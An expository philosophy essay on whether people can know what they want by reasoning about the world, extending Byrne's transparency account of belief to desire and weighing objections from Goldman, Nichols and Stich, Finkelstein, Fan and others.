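# Knowing What One Wants by Reasoning About the World: The Transparency Method for Desire

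## How people know their own beliefs by considering the world

People who use the transparency method answer a question about their own mind by answering a question about the world. For example, someone who wonders whether they believe that the shops are open considers whether the shops are open, and learns what they believe from their answer. Many philosophers think that people ordinarily know their own beliefs in this way. The claim that people can also learn what they want this way is more controversial, and the argument about wants starts from the account of belief.

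That account goes back to a passage in Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans imagines someone asking him whether he thinks there is going to be a third world war. To answer, he considers exactly the same things he would consider if asked whether there will be one, and does not search his mind for a belief about it. When people ascribe beliefs to themselves, Evans wrote, their "eyes are, so to speak, or occasionally literally, directed outward". Philosophers call the question about belief "transparent" to the question about the war because one looks through the first to the second.

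Evans's claim that he *must* answer in this way is too strong. As Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) point out in *Eyes Directed Outward*, a person can properly reply, without considering geopolitics, that they have never thought about the matter and have no view. The more defensible claim is that a person *can* settle the question about their belief by settling the question about the world.

Philosophers also disagree about what considering the world involves. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), took it to mean weighing reasons. Barz (2019), in *The puzzle of transparency and how to solve it*, objects that weighing the evidence may create a belief that was not there when the question came up, or may hide one that was. For example, a superstitious person who weighs the evidence will conclude that they lack a belief they in fact hold. Barz prefers a version in which one puts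 the question to oneself and notes the answer that comes spontaneously. Alex Byrne, who has worked out the method in most detail, allows both. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), he contrasts working out whether Obama will be re-elected with recalling that Obama was born in Hawaii. In both cases, one reaches a claim about the world and then moves from it to a claim about oneself.

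### Privileged and peculiar access

People seem to be in a special position to know their own minds, and a theory of self-knowledge should explain why. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne uses two office workers, Jim and Pam, to distinguish two things this can mean. Jim believes that it is raining and wants a cup of tea, and he knows both things about himself. He also thinks that Pam believes it is raining and wants a cup of coffee.

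People have *privileged access* to their own minds if they are more likely to be right about them than about other minds or their surroundings. Suppose Pam arrives with a dripping umbrella and Jim concludes that it is raining, when the rain has already stopped. He is wrong about the weather, but he still knows that he believes it is raining. He can just as easily be wrong about what Pam wants. He might think she wants coffee because she usually has one at this hour and is walking towards the kitchen, when she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit.

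Byrne allows that the privilege may be weaker for desires than for beliefs. If Jim said he wanted to run the company, his colleagues might reasonably wonder whether he really did. But people would normally accept his claim to want tea, and Byrne doesn't attribute this to politeness, since Jim will drink the tea and be visibly satisfied if he is given it.

People have *peculiar access* to their own minds if they can know them in a way that they can't use to know anyone else's. Jim can know that he wants tea while sitting still and saying nothing, but he has to ask Pam or watch what she does to find out what she wants.

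People can have their own way of knowing about a mental state without knowing about it better than others do. For example, they have their own way of telling that they are anxious or depressed, but they are not especially good at it, and a friend may be the better judge. Byrne remarks that the old joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine! How am I?" is not much of a joke when it comes to moods. Neither kind of access means that people know everything in their own minds. Suppose Pam has the name of a new officemate on the tip of her tongue. She believes that his name is Andy, since otherwise nothing would explain her recalling it on the train home, but she can't yet know that she believes it.

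### The belief rule

Byrne explains both kinds of access using *epistemic rules*, which are conditionals of the form "If conditions C obtain, believe that p", where p stands for any statement. His example is "If the clouds are dark grey, believe that it will rain soon". A person *follows* this rule when she believes that it will rain soon because she recognises that the clouds are dark grey. Recognising something implies knowing it, so she can follow the rule only if the clouds are dark grey. She merely *tries to follow* it when she believes that it will rain soon because she believes, rightly or wrongly, that the clouds are dark grey. A rule is good if following it tends to produce knowledge.

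The rule for belief, which Byrne labels BEL, is:

> If p, believe that you believe that p.

When Jim looks out of the window and recognises that it is raining, he knows, and therefore believes, that it is raining. If he then concludes "I believe that it is raining", his conclusion is true, because he could not have recognised that it was raining without believing it. Byrne calls the rule *self-verifying* because anyone who follows it ends up with a true belief about what they believe. The rule about clouds is not self-verifying, since dark clouds sometimes pass over without rain.

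The rule leads to a true conclusion even when p is false. For example, someone might believe, purely on a fortune-teller's word, that they will meet a beautiful stranger when no stranger is coming. They reason from "I will meet a beautiful stranger" to "I believe that I will meet a beautiful stranger." The premise is false and they had no good reason to accept it, but the conclusion is true because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. Byrne calls the rule *strongly* self-verifying because merely trying to follow it guarantees a true conclusion. Someone who predicts rain from a false belief about the clouds has no such guarantee.

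The method has two small gaps. Inference takes time, so the belief could in principle vanish before the person reaches the conclusion. Byrne sets this aside because the inference has only one step. Fricke (2009), in *Evans and First Person Authority*, points out that the content might also change on the way, so that a person starts from one thought and ascribes a different one to themselves. Fricke answers that people hold on to a thought for a moment whenever they reason. Going from "p" and "q" to "p and q" takes the same skill, and hardly anyone wonders afterward whether the first thought turned into something else.

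The rule fails when Jim applies it to a colleague. If he followed the rule "If p, believe that Pam believes that p", he would conclude from the coin in his pocket that Pam believes there is a coin in his pocket, when she probably has no idea. If Jim reasons from a premise, he must believe it, but Pam need not. Byrne uses this difference to explain why Jim's access to his own beliefs is both privileged and peculiar. It is privileged because the rule can hardly lead him wrong about himself, and peculiar because he can't use the rule to find out what others believe.

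### The puzzle of transparency

Even so, the inference from p to "I believe that p" looks terrible. Peterson (2018), reviewing Byrne's book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of the world's tallest living person, who is 8 feet 3 inches tall. That fact does not entail, or even make it probable, that any particular person believes it. In general, the truth of p is poor evidence that one believes that p. Matthew Boyle, replying to Byrne in 2011, complained that Byrne has people drawing "a mad inference". Replacing the premise "p" with "I accept that p" does not help. The new premise would be excellent evidence, but a person who has it already knows something about their own mind, and that knowledge is what needed explaining.

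Byrne replies that the step is reliable even though the premise is poor evidence, because the resulting belief is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. The fortune-teller case raises a further problem, since many philosophers hold that one cannot get knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood. They base this on Gettier cases, in which a person reaches a true conclusion from a false premise by luck. Byrne argues that luck is what prevents knowledge in those cases, because their conclusions could easily have been false, whereas the conclusion "I believe that I will meet a beautiful stranger" could not. He does not claim to prove that the belief rule yields knowledge, since safety may not be sufficient for it. He argues that people plausibly do reason this way already, so anyone who thinks the method is defective has the burden of showing that it is.

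Barz accepts that the rule is reliable but denies that this is enough. He borrows an example from the epistemologist Laurence BonJour, in which a clairvoyant's hunches are always right but he has no idea that he has the gift. From the clairvoyant's point of view, the hunches come from nowhere, and it does not seem rational for him to trust them. Someone who uses the belief rule appears to be in the same position. Telling them how reliable the rule is would not help, because to use this information they would have to know that they were applying the rule, and therefore that they had judged that p, which is itself self-knowledge.

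Conlan and colleagues go further and doubt that anyone follows the rule. Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it does not. Under the rule, everyone should believe that they believe whichever is true, but nobody does this or feels at fault for not doing it. If we rewrite the rule to begin "when your enquiry leads you to conclude that p", a person must already know what they have concluded in order to follow it. The planet example works better against the rule as a standing instruction than against Byrne's definition of following a rule, which concerns what causes a belief, because a fact that nobody has recognised causes no beliefs. Conlan and colleagues anticipate a reply like this. They argue that if the transition is only a causal pattern, with no reasoning in it, then it looks like the product of a special mechanism for self-knowledge, which Byrne wants to do without.

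Boyle has since offered a different solution, which Byrne (2025) examines in *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection*. For Boyle, a person who judges that there will be a war is already implicitly aware of believing it, and saying "I believe that there will be a war" only makes this awareness explicit, so no mad inference is needed. Boyle supports his view partly with an example about intention. Someone who has decided to go shopping starts planning the bus journey, while someone who merely predicts that they will end up at the shops might not. Byrne accepts this difference in behaviour but denies that it shows any awareness of the intention. He takes it to show only that a belief that comes from a decision plays a different role from one that comes from a prediction. His reply to the example seems right, but it doesn't make his own inference look more rational.

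### Why belief and desire stand or fall together

The transparency method has three main rivals. On the *inner-sense* view, which David Armstrong defended, people detect their mental states with something like an internal scanner. On a second view, people infer their own states from their behaviour, just as they infer other people's. This view is usually attributed to Gilbert Ryle, though Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, doubts that Ryle held it in such a crude form. Expressivists such as Dorit Bar-On hold that a person who says "I want tea" is expressing the want rather than reporting a discovery about it.

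One of Byrne's motives for extending his method beyond belief is *economy*. A theory of self-knowledge is economical if it appeals only to abilities that people need anyway for knowing about other things, and extravagant if it adds another, such as a scanner. Inference from behaviour is economical, but it cannot account for Jim, who knows that he wants tea before he has done anything about it. The transparency method needs only judgements about the world, the concepts of belief and desire, and an ability to reason from those judgements to conclusions about one's own mind. Byrne also cites Sydney Shoemaker's observation that nobody seems to be "self-blind". A self-blind person would have intact reason and intelligence but could learn about their own mind only as they learn about other people's. There is no known case, as one would expect if self-knowledge takes only ordinary reasoning.

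This account may be less economical than it seems. In *Byrne on transparent introspection*, Roche asks why people ever start making the odd transition from a judgement about the world to a belief about their own minds. If they are born with a tendency to do this, the tendency begins to resemble the special mechanism it was meant to replace, and if they learn to do it, the account needs to explain how. In a later paper, *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, Roche (2023) suggests that people come upon the method because they need some way to know their own minds, but he presents this as speculation.

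The other motive is *unification*, the idea that people know all their mental states in broadly the same way. If people instead knew their beliefs by the belief rule but their sensations by a scanner, the scanner could break down while their reasoning survived. Someone in this condition would have to infer that she probably had an itch in her shin from noticing that she was scratching it. A similar breakdown for desire would produce someone who knew what she believed as well as anyone else does, but had to work out what she wanted by observing her own behavior. Such people do not seem to exist, so Byrne concludes that the abilities to know one's various mental states go together.

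If people know their beliefs by reasoning from the world, and the same capacity serves for every kind of mental state, then people must also be able to learn what they want by reasoning from the world. Some critics say they cannot, because no question about the world matches a question about desire. People plainly do know much of what they want, so if the critics are right, they must know it by some other means. By the unification argument, that other means should serve for belief as well, and the belief rule would not be how people know their beliefs. Byrne accepts that if the method is hopeless for desire, one should reject the account of belief too.

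Byrne's argument is only as strong as the claim that nobody loses one kind of self-knowledge while keeping the rest, and Roche's review gives a good reason to doubt that anyone would have noticed such a loss. A person who lost direct access to her wants could still guess them from her circumstances and behaviour. The guesses might feel direct to her, as people's confabulated explanations of their own behaviour often do. If such cases could go undetected, their apparent absence shows little, and the method might work only for belief and perception. Byrne's argument is then a reason to look for a version that works for desire, but it does not show that there must be one.

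Any version of this method for desire will also need a different source of reliability. Nobody infers that they want a beer from the premise that they have one; people often know that they want a beer because, as they are well aware, there is none in the house. They must therefore reason from some other premise. Reasoning from a premise requires believing it, which is enough to make the belief rule almost infallible, but believing a premise doesn't guarantee that a person wants anything.

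## The objection that no question about the world matches "What do you want?"

Suppose a friend asks a football fan whether she hopes her team won yesterday. If the fan considers whether the team won, she will learn only what she believes, and she may believe they lost while hoping they won. Alvin Goldman, who devised the case, asks what question about the world she is supposed to consider instead.

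Goldman raised the case as an objection to Robert Gordon, who had renamed the transparency method and wanted to use it more widely. In what Gordon calls an *ascent routine*, a person reports an attitude by reusing the process that answers a lower-level question about the world. For example, they answer "Do I believe that it is raining?" by reusing the process that answers "Is it raining?", which is lower-level because it concerns only the weather. Gordon is also a founder of simulation theory, on which people understand other minds by simulating them with their own. Many philosophers assumed that this requires people to recognise their own mental states first. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) still rejects that assumption as needlessly elaborate, and ascent routines offer a way to do without it.

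Hope is a problem for ascent routines because it can have the same content as other attitudes. In *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, John Michael points out that one person may hope that the Yankees will win while another predicts it. Neither can tell which attitude they have by reusing the thought "the Yankees will win".

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, extend the complaint to desire. People easily answer "What do you want to do?", "What are you going to do?" and "What are you imagining?", but Nichols and Stich see no plausible way to recast these as questions about the world. They find the same problem with "What are you thinking about?" and "How did you figure that out?", so they doubt that ascent routines work even for all of a person's thoughts.

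David Finkelstein similarly objects that no question about the world stands to "Do I want X?" as "Is p true?" stands to "Do I believe that p?" He later considered a proposal, set out in Fan's *Transparent Self-Knowledge of Attitudes and Emotions*, that a person might find out whether they want something by asking whether they rationally ought to want it. Finkelstein answers with two examples about other attitudes. Max has a phobia of spiders and knows that his fear is irrational, yet he can say with complete authority that he is afraid of the one on his pillow. Finkelstein himself is fond of Sadie, a friend's dog he sometimes looks after, and has no trouble knowing that he is, though he doesn't think reason requires him to be.

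### "Do I want this?" and "What do I want?"

Finkelstein raises a different question from Nichols and Stich. "Do I want X?" is a yes-or-no question about a specific thing. To answer "What do you want to do?", a person has to think of something before they can consider whether they want it.

Under Byrne's rules for desire, a person should believe that they want to do something if it is the best option, or a desirable one. They can apply such a rule only once they have an option in mind. In Byrne's example in reply to Nichols and Stich, a companion supplies the options by naming two restaurants. The rules, if they work at all, can therefore answer "Do I want X?" but cannot produce candidate answers to "What do I want?"

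The objection is weaker than it seems because belief also lacks a matching question about the world. Nobody could answer "What do you believe?" by working through everything that is true, and few people would reject the belief rule for that reason. In practice people ask something narrower, such as what someone thinks the weather will be. The person then works out what the weather will be and applies the belief rule to the answer. Likewise, someone asked what they want to eat can look at the menu or recall what is in the fridge. They need memory, perception and imagination to decide what to eat anyway, so using them here adds no special ability to Byrne's account.

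It is harder to explain why the right candidates come up. A child who is asked what she wants for her birthday may say "a bicycle" at once, without considering the thousand other presents that would be nice to have. Probably she already wants a bicycle, and that desire brings bicycles to mind. Byrne can accept this, since a desire can affect what she thinks about without her knowing that she has it, just as thirst makes people think of water. But then her answer is reliable partly because of what came to mind, and her judgement that a bicycle would be a good present explains less of her self-knowledge than the rule suggests.

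### A mechanism that copies desires

Nichols and Stich propose a version of inner sense. They picture beliefs as being in one "box" in the mind and desires in another. To say that states are in the same box just means that they have similar causes and effects. If someone believes that Socrates was an Athenian, a representation with that content is in their Belief Box. A *monitoring mechanism* copies the representation, embeds the copy in "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the Belief Box. The person then believes that they believe that Socrates was an Athenian.

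For desire, the mechanism would copy a representation from the Desire Box and embed it in "I desire that ___". The result would again go into the Belief Box, because it is a belief about a desire. Nichols and Stich stress how simple such a device would be to build. It would also handle Goldman's case if hopes are stored separately from beliefs, since the mechanism could add "I hope that" to representations it found among the hopes.

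Nichols and Stich, like Byrne, need to explain how candidate answers to "What do you want?" come to mind, even though their Desire Box already contains everything the person wants. Most people have many wants, from a drink of water to a comfortable old age. Nichols and Stich say that the mechanism makes its copies when something activates it, but they don't explain why the question "What do you want to do tonight?" should bring the cinema to mind rather than a comfortable old age.

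They also need to explain why people who are asked what they want so often think about the things on offer. They could reply that thinking about two films makes a person want to see one of them, and the mechanism then copies that want. This reply is reasonable, so observing that people attend to the options is not enough to refute them.

Goldman proposes instead that people recognise their attitudes by how those attitudes feel. This has some appeal for a craving or a strong hope. Nichols and Stich object that someone might be able to tell from a feeling that they want something, but not what they want. For people to identify the content by feeling as well, every content would need its own feeling, and believing that 17 is prime does not seem to feel different from believing that 19 is.

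Nichols and Stich support their mechanism with clinical evidence. Their main opponents are psychologists such as Alison Gopnik, who hold that people work out their own mental states using the same psychological knowledge, or "theory of mind", that they apply to others. If Nichols and Stich are right that a separate monitoring mechanism detects one's own states, either one should sometimes be damaged while the other is intact. They suggest that only theory of mind is damaged in autism, and only the monitoring mechanism in some cases of schizophrenia.

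Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith (1985) found that autistic children with an average age of about 12 failed a test of whether they understood that someone else had a false belief, while children with Down's syndrome did well on it. Yet autistic people can often describe their own minds. Russell Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith (1994) gave beepers to three adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis for autistic people with near-normal IQs, and asked them to write down what they were experiencing whenever the beeper sounded. One was trying to figure out why a new key did not work, and was picturing his hand turning it in the lock. Another was picturing an old woman he had seen struggling to cross the street, and felt sympathy for her.

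Some of the evidence concerns desire. Temple Grandin, who is autistic, remembers a car journey from before she could speak, when her mother wanted her to wear a hat. She reasoned that the only way to show she did not want to wear it was to scream and throw it on the floor. Tager-Flusberg (1993) found that autistic children hardly talked about believing or thinking, but talked about desire and perception more than children with Down's syndrome of the same mental age did.

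This evidence has limits. All three adults passed simple theory-of-mind tests, so they did not lack a theory of mind. The third adult, Peter, reported nothing when the beeper sounded, and he also understood other minds least well of the three, as Gopnik's side would predict. Nichols and Stich reply that Peter could discuss his current experience in interviews. Even if they are right about autism, that is no reason to prefer their mechanism to the transparency method, because a person could be good at moving from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" while being bad at working out what other people believe.

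The evidence from schizophrenia matters more to Byrne, who relies on there being no self-blind people. Patients who could reason normally about minds but had lost direct access to their own would come close to being self-blind. Nichols and Stich point to patients with *passivity experiences*, who feel that something outside them controls their actions or thoughts. Christopher Frith and Corcoran (1996) found that these patients answered theory-of-mind questions quite well. Hurlburt (1990) gave beepers to four people with schizophrenia. One, who had symptoms throughout, could not do the task at all, and another could do it only until his symptoms appeared.

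Two patients are a very small sample, and someone having a psychotic episode might fail any task that required them to stop and describe something. People can also have passivity experiences without being ignorant of their own minds. One patient reported that a "phrenological vacuum extractor" had sucked the thoughts out of their head, but began the report with "I am thinking about my mother". This patient knew what the thoughts were about, but was deluded about what had happened to those thoughts.

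For desire, Nichols and Stich suggest looking at *anarchic hand*, a condition in which one hand makes purposeful movements that the patient doesn't intend. A 63-year-old woman found, to her dismay, that her left hand had taken fish bones from the leftovers and put them in her mouth. They propose that she may have wanted to taste the bones, but her monitoring mechanism failed to detect the desire. This assumes that one of her desires moved the hand. If her dismay is a good guide, she had no such desire for the mechanism to detect.

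None of these patients clearly lost the ability to know what they wanted while keeping the ability to know what they believed. Nichols and Stich leave open whether one mechanism serves all the attitudes or several do. If desire has its own mechanism, it should sometimes fail while the others work, and Nichols and Stich would have to explain why nobody has described such a case.

### Saying "I want that" without reporting a discovery

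Finkelstein, like Bar-On, is an expressivist. He denies that people ordinarily detect their wants, so he doesn't need to find a mechanism by which they do. On this view, when a child reaches for a toy and says "I want that", her words express the want, as her reaching does. Blackwood, in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*, traces the view to Wittgenstein and notes that it does not require the speaker to have a further thought about her own state.

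Finkelstein adds that the child's words make a claim, which can be true or false. If they really express a want for the toy, she wants it and the claim is true. This explains why people normally take her word for it. The account also fits Finkelstein's own examples well, since Max's shout about the spider expresses his fear whether or not he thinks the fear is reasonable.

Fan objects that such words may not express the emotion they mention. Suppose Max glimpses a spider, his heart races, and he shouts that he is afraid. He then recognises it as his brother's tarantula and realises that he never believed it was fearsome. Fan concludes that the shout expressed only a bodily reaction, because real fear must come from a belief that the thing is fearsome. But a phobia is a fear that persists without that belief. An expressivist can say that Max was briefly afraid and then calmed down.

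Silent self-knowledge is a more serious problem. Byrne's office worker Jim can know that he wants tea without saying so, and he can use that knowledge to decide whether to get up now or wait until after a meeting. An expressivist might say that Jim expresses the want to himself in thought, but it would still be unclear how expressing a want gives him knowledge he can reason from. Also, people sometimes have nothing to express until they have answered the question. Someone asked whether they want to move abroad may have no idea until they have thought about it for a week.

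Expressivists can respond by aiming to explain less. Freitag and Bräuer (2022), in *The transparency of expressivism*, argue that Evans conflated two claims. One is that looking at the sky can justify someone in believing that they believe it will rain. The other is that it can justify them in *saying* "I believe it will rain". An expressivist can accept the claim about speech and reject the one about belief. Applied to desire, this would explain why Jim can properly say "I want tea", but leave open how he knows it is true.

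### Gordon's and Fan's replies

Andreotta notes that Gordon calls Goldman's complaint the "belief only" objection. In *Ascent routines for propositional attitudes* (2007), Gordon replies that the objection depends on a tacit assumption that ascent routines don't need. He claims that without this assumption, there is a procedure for finding a lower-level utterance to match any attitude. He supports this with research on children's first uses of words for attitudes.

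An utterance can be a demand or a plea as well as a statement. A toddler who wants juice may say "Juice!", and could later learn to say "I want juice" in the same situations, without first looking inward to identify the state as a desire. A football fan might say "Please let them have won!" before she hears the result, and later say "I hope they won" instead. If ascent routines can start from demands and pleas, it no longer matters that hoping and predicting have the same content, because the fan would not voice a prediction as a plea.

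This would be a good answer to Goldman, but it would give up part of the transparency method. "Juice!" is not an answer to a question about the world, so Nichols and Stich could still be right that no such question matches "What do you want?" The account would also resemble expressivism and share its difficulty in explaining how people know desires they don't express. A polite guest who wants the last potato knows that he wants it, though he would never say "Potato!" He might go through the process that would lead him to say it and stop before speaking, but the account would then have to explain how he knows what he would have said. Research on children's early words may show how people learn to say "I want" without showing how adults know what they want.

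Fan accepts that the question must be about the world but argues that Finkelstein chose the wrong question. People find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, not whether they ought to believe it. Someone who accepts Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet, may think that they ought to believe in God and still not believe. Richard Moran's account relies on a tighter connection, since to believe something just is to hold it true. Fan takes a similar connection for desire from Donald Davidson, who treated a desire for something as a judgement that it is desirable. Other attitudes correspond to other evaluative words, so Finkelstein should ask whether Sadie is lovable.

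Fan argues that nobody could be fond of a dog such as Sadie without judging her lovable. Even if this is so, the method requires the converse, that anyone who judges a dog lovable is fond of her, because it takes a person from the judgement to the attitude. Visitors to a dogs' home may judge every puppy there lovable without becoming fond of each one. The step is safe for belief because anyone who judges that something is true thereby believes it.

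Fan notices a similar gap in the case of a chain-smoker who judges it desirable to quit but does not want to. Fan replies that the smoker also finds smoking desirable, and that a judgement need not lead to action on its own. That may explain why the smoker doesn't quit, but the example was about someone who doesn't want to quit.

For emotions, Fan proposes only a causal connection. On this view, Max can find out whether he is afraid by asking whether there is a spider in his room and whether having one there is dangerous. Fan accepts that this method is only generally reliable. But Max knows that he is afraid even though he also knows that the spider is harmless. The method would lead him to conclude that he isn't afraid, so he must know that he is in some other way.

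Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, offers a general explanation of why questions about value do not match "What do you want?" Someone who sincerely answers that it is hot outside uses the same ability they use in believing it. A question about the world can tell someone whether they have another attitude, such as desire, only if answering it uses the ability to have that attitude. Judging something desirable does not meet this condition, because people can judge a thing desirable without wanting it.

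Shimamura's own question is whether one will bring something about, regardless of whether there is evidence that one will. The condition about evidence rules out mere predictions. Someone who always wakes at seven can predict that they will get up at seven tomorrow without particularly wanting to. Shimamura then weakens the question to cover wants that are outweighed by stronger ones, as well as hopes and wishes for things the person cannot bring about. The question is a better fit for "What are you going to do?", which is on Nichols and Stich's list and was already about the world.

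Shimamura's question fits wanting less well. A tired student who is afraid of failing an exam may say, "I will study, though I do not want to." By Shimamura's method, the student desires to study. Shimamura accepts this because he uses "desire" for anything that motivates a person. But the student would answer no to "Do you want to study?", and Byrne's rules for desire are meant to give that same answer.

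## A choice between two restaurants, and two rules for knowing what one wants

Byrne answers critics such as Nichols and Stich with an example about choosing a restaurant. A companion asks whether he wants to eat at a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant across the road. He thinks about the food at each place, the sushi bar's cool Zen interior, the Indian restaurant's garish decor, and the bother of getting across town. He decides, probably quickly, that the Indian restaurant is the best option, and replies that he wants to go there.

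He answered by considering food, decor and distance, and did not have to consider what he currently wanted. So there does seem to be a question about the world that goes with "Do you want to go to the Indian restaurant?", namely whether going there is the best thing to do.

One might object that Byrne did not find out what he wanted, because he had no such desire until his companion asked. Byrne accepts that he makes up his mind in this example, but he thinks people often answer in the same way when they already have the desire. Sometimes a person simply remembers wanting to go to the Indian restaurant. At other times, it comes to mind that the Indian restaurant is the best place to eat, and the person infers that they want to go there.

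Cortés Bau (2024), in *Transparent Desires and the Uniformity of Self-Knowledge*, doubts that the method applies beyond cases of making up one's mind. Clara, who is hungry, looks at several food stands and realises on seeing the pizza place that she wants pizza. Cortés Bau thinks that she has made up her mind by comparing the options. If she had woken from a nap thinking "I want some pizza", she would not have deliberated, and Cortés Bau concludes that she would need another way of knowing what she wants. But Byrne's method doesn't require deliberation. Clara might wake up thinking that pizza would be lovely, and conclude from this that she wants some. The example seems to rule this out only because it begins with her thinking about what she wants.

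### The best-option rule

Byrne's first attempt at a rule for desire, which he labels DES*, generalises from the restaurant case:

> If doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it.

Byrne limits his discussion to desires to do things. For simplicity, he leaves out other desires, such as wanting to receive the Nobel Prize or wanting global warming to end, which he expects to raise no serious difficulties of their own.

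The best-option rule fails even in the dinner case. Suppose Byrne would be delighted to eat at either place but slightly prefers the Indian restaurant. He also wants to go to the sushi bar, and he easily knows that he does. The rule can't explain how he knows this, because the sushi bar is only his second-best option. This is *under-generation*, a failure to yield self-knowledge that people plainly have.

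Now suppose that Byrne dislikes both cuisines and doesn't much like his companion either. If he backed out, the companion would take great offence and refuse to publish Byrne's poetry. The Indian restaurant is the best of a bad set of options, so he goes. As he struggles through a curry too hot for him while his companion talks about golf, he thinks that he really does not want to be doing this. The best-option rule would have led him to believe that he wanted to go. This is a case of *over-generation*, in which a rule yields a self-ascription (a judgement that one is in a certain mental state) that people do not make.

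### Must people want whatever they do on purpose?

Many philosophers would insist that Byrne did want to go to the dinner, since he went intentionally. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel held that intentionally pursuing a goal is enough to make it appropriate to ascribe to someone a desire for that goal. He thought this was trivial, since if concern for another person's interests moves someone to act, it follows that they have the relevant desire.

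Byrne calls this a dogma and points out that Nagel gives no argument for it. Acting on purpose takes more than a belief, but what's added could be an intention, and a person can intend to sit through a boring dinner without wanting to. Byrne suspects that Nagel was using "desire" in a technical sense that covers anything that motivates a person. The claim may well be true in that sense, but then it isn't about wanting in the ordinary sense.

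He also argues that he can leave open whether he wants to go. An ordinary person in his position would deny wanting to. Even if he does want to go, he doesn't know it, so a rule that led him to believe it would not describe how he thinks about himself.

This protects Byrne's objection to the best-option rule, but he can't stay neutral for long. If Nagel were right, the diner would be wrong in sincerely believing that he did not want to go, and so would everyone who reluctantly goes to a dull meeting. Such mistakes would be common, and people's access to their own desires would look much less privileged. Byrne therefore needs ordinary wanting to be narrower than motivation. Shimamura agrees that "want" has a natural narrower sense but complains that Byrne does not explain what it involves besides motivation. Until he does, one can test his rules only against what people would say about themselves.

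### The desirability rule

Going to the sushi bar is not the best option, but it is a desirable one, and the tedious dinner is not. Byrne therefore replaces his first rule with another, which he labels DES:

> If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

He uses "desirable" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s sense of "Pleasant, delectable, choice, excellent, goodly". The sushi bar is a short cab ride away, the mackerel is delicious, and he is sure to have a good time. If the Indian restaurant were closed, he would happily go to the sushi bar instead, without considering leftovers or a takeaway pizza.

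Byrne adds a second rule for the tedious dinner: if doing something is an *undesirable* option, believe that you do not want to do it. The desirability rule alone would explain why the diner doesn't conclude that he wants to go, but not how he knows that he doesn't want to.

The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented to illustrate the two main rules. The option with the highest score on each evening is the best one, and an option that scores 6 or more counts as desirable. A dash means the rule yields no self-ascription.

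| Evening | Option | Score | Best-option rule | Desirability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good company | Indian restaurant | 9 | "I want to" | "I want to" |
| Good company | Sushi bar | 8 | – | "I want to" |
| Good company | Leftovers at home | 5 | – | – |
| Tedious companion | Indian restaurant | 3 | "I want to" | – |
| Tedious companion | Sushi bar | 2 | – | – |
| Tedious companion | Cancel and cause offence | 1 | – | – |

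The best-option rule misses the diner's desire for sushi on the good evening, and on the bad evening it implies that he wants a dinner he dreads. The desirability rule avoids both mistakes because it compares each option with a fixed standard instead of with the other options. If a score of 3 or less counts as undesirable, the companion rule also implies that he wants none of the options on the bad evening. None of the rules determines whether he wants the leftovers, which are neither desirable nor undesirable, although he could presumably say whether he does.

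The results depend on how desirable an option must be to pass the test. Byrne requires it to be desirable outright and not merely in some respect. *Knowing Our Desires*, an early conference version of a paper by Lauren Ashwell, discusses a looser sense in which an option is valuable if there is something to be said for it. Burning the family photographs meets that standard because it would keep a person warm on a cold night, but hardly anyone wants to do it. Shimamura imagines an economist who finds that kidnapping is highly profitable in certain countries but has no desire to kidnap anyone. The published version of Ashwell's paper, *Deep, dark…or transparent?* (2012), adds that if the sense is weak enough, anything a person intends to do may count as valuable. The tedious dinner would then pass the test, and over-generation would return.

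A very high threshold would be no better. People want plenty of things that are neither excellent nor delectable, such as a biscuit from the office tin. Byrne needs a standard in between, and he conveys it more with examples than with a definition.

Conlan and colleagues see a deeper problem. Byrne concedes in his 2018 book that the relevant sense of "desirable" is easy to miss. If so, people can easily misunderstand the question whether an option is desirable, though nobody misunderstands the question whether they want it. It is then unclear why they would answer the clear question by way of the confusing one. Byrne could answer that philosophers get confused when they try to define the word, but a diner who asks himself whether sushi would be nice tonight understands the question. This seems a fair answer, although it makes the theory harder to test, since a critic who finds a counterexample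 may always have used the wrong sense of "desirable".

### How the rule could give knowledge

In Byrne's example, an office worker named Pam would be better off walking the three miles to work tomorrow, because she would avoid hours in an unexpected traffic jam and her foresight would earn her a promotion. But she knows none of this and wants only to drive. So the fact that an option is desirable is poor evidence that a particular person wants it.

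Unlike the belief rule, the desirability rule does not guarantee a true conclusion, since a person can judge a bike ride desirable and stay on the sofa without wanting to go. Byrne answers that such cases are unusual and that people mostly want the options they know to be desirable, so someone who follows the rule will usually form a true belief about what they want. He calls the rule *practically* self-verifying for this reason. As with belief, he does not claim to have proved that the rule yields knowledge, but he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who deny it.

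Pam's case does not undermine this reply. She doesn't know that walking is desirable, so she can't follow the rule to conclude that she wants to walk. The reply depends on how often people want what they themselves judge desirable.

This is also how Byrne explains privileged access. Suppose the Indian restaurant's cook left last week and the food is now dreadful. The diner has not heard, so he judges that dinner there would be delightful, and he wants to go. His belief about what he wants is true even though his judgement about the restaurant is false. Byrne calls the rule *strongly* practically self-verifying because it usually leads to a true conclusion even from a false premise.

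A person's access to their desires is then only as secure as the match between their judgements and their desires. Roche remarks that Byrne does little more than assert that they match. Byrne also leaves open whether the match is just a fact about people, or part of what it is to desire something or to be rational.

Peculiar access would follow if the rule worked only in one's own case. Pam's walk suggests that it does, because anyone who inferred from the merits of walking that Pam wanted to walk would be wrong. But Cortés Bau describes a challenge that Doyle raises in a review of Byrne's book. Doyle proposes a rule for a third person: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that Alex wants to do it. If anyone can recognise what is desirable, and Alex generally wants desirable things, this rule should usually give true beliefs about Alex. Other people could then learn what Alex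 wants in the same way that Alex does.

Byrne could say that what is desirable varies from person to person. Cortés Bau argues that the method would then no longer rely on reasoning about the world, because people would have to consult their own attitudes to judge what is desirable. To judge whether a game of chess would be desirable, for example, they would have to consider whether they find chess pleasant or boring.

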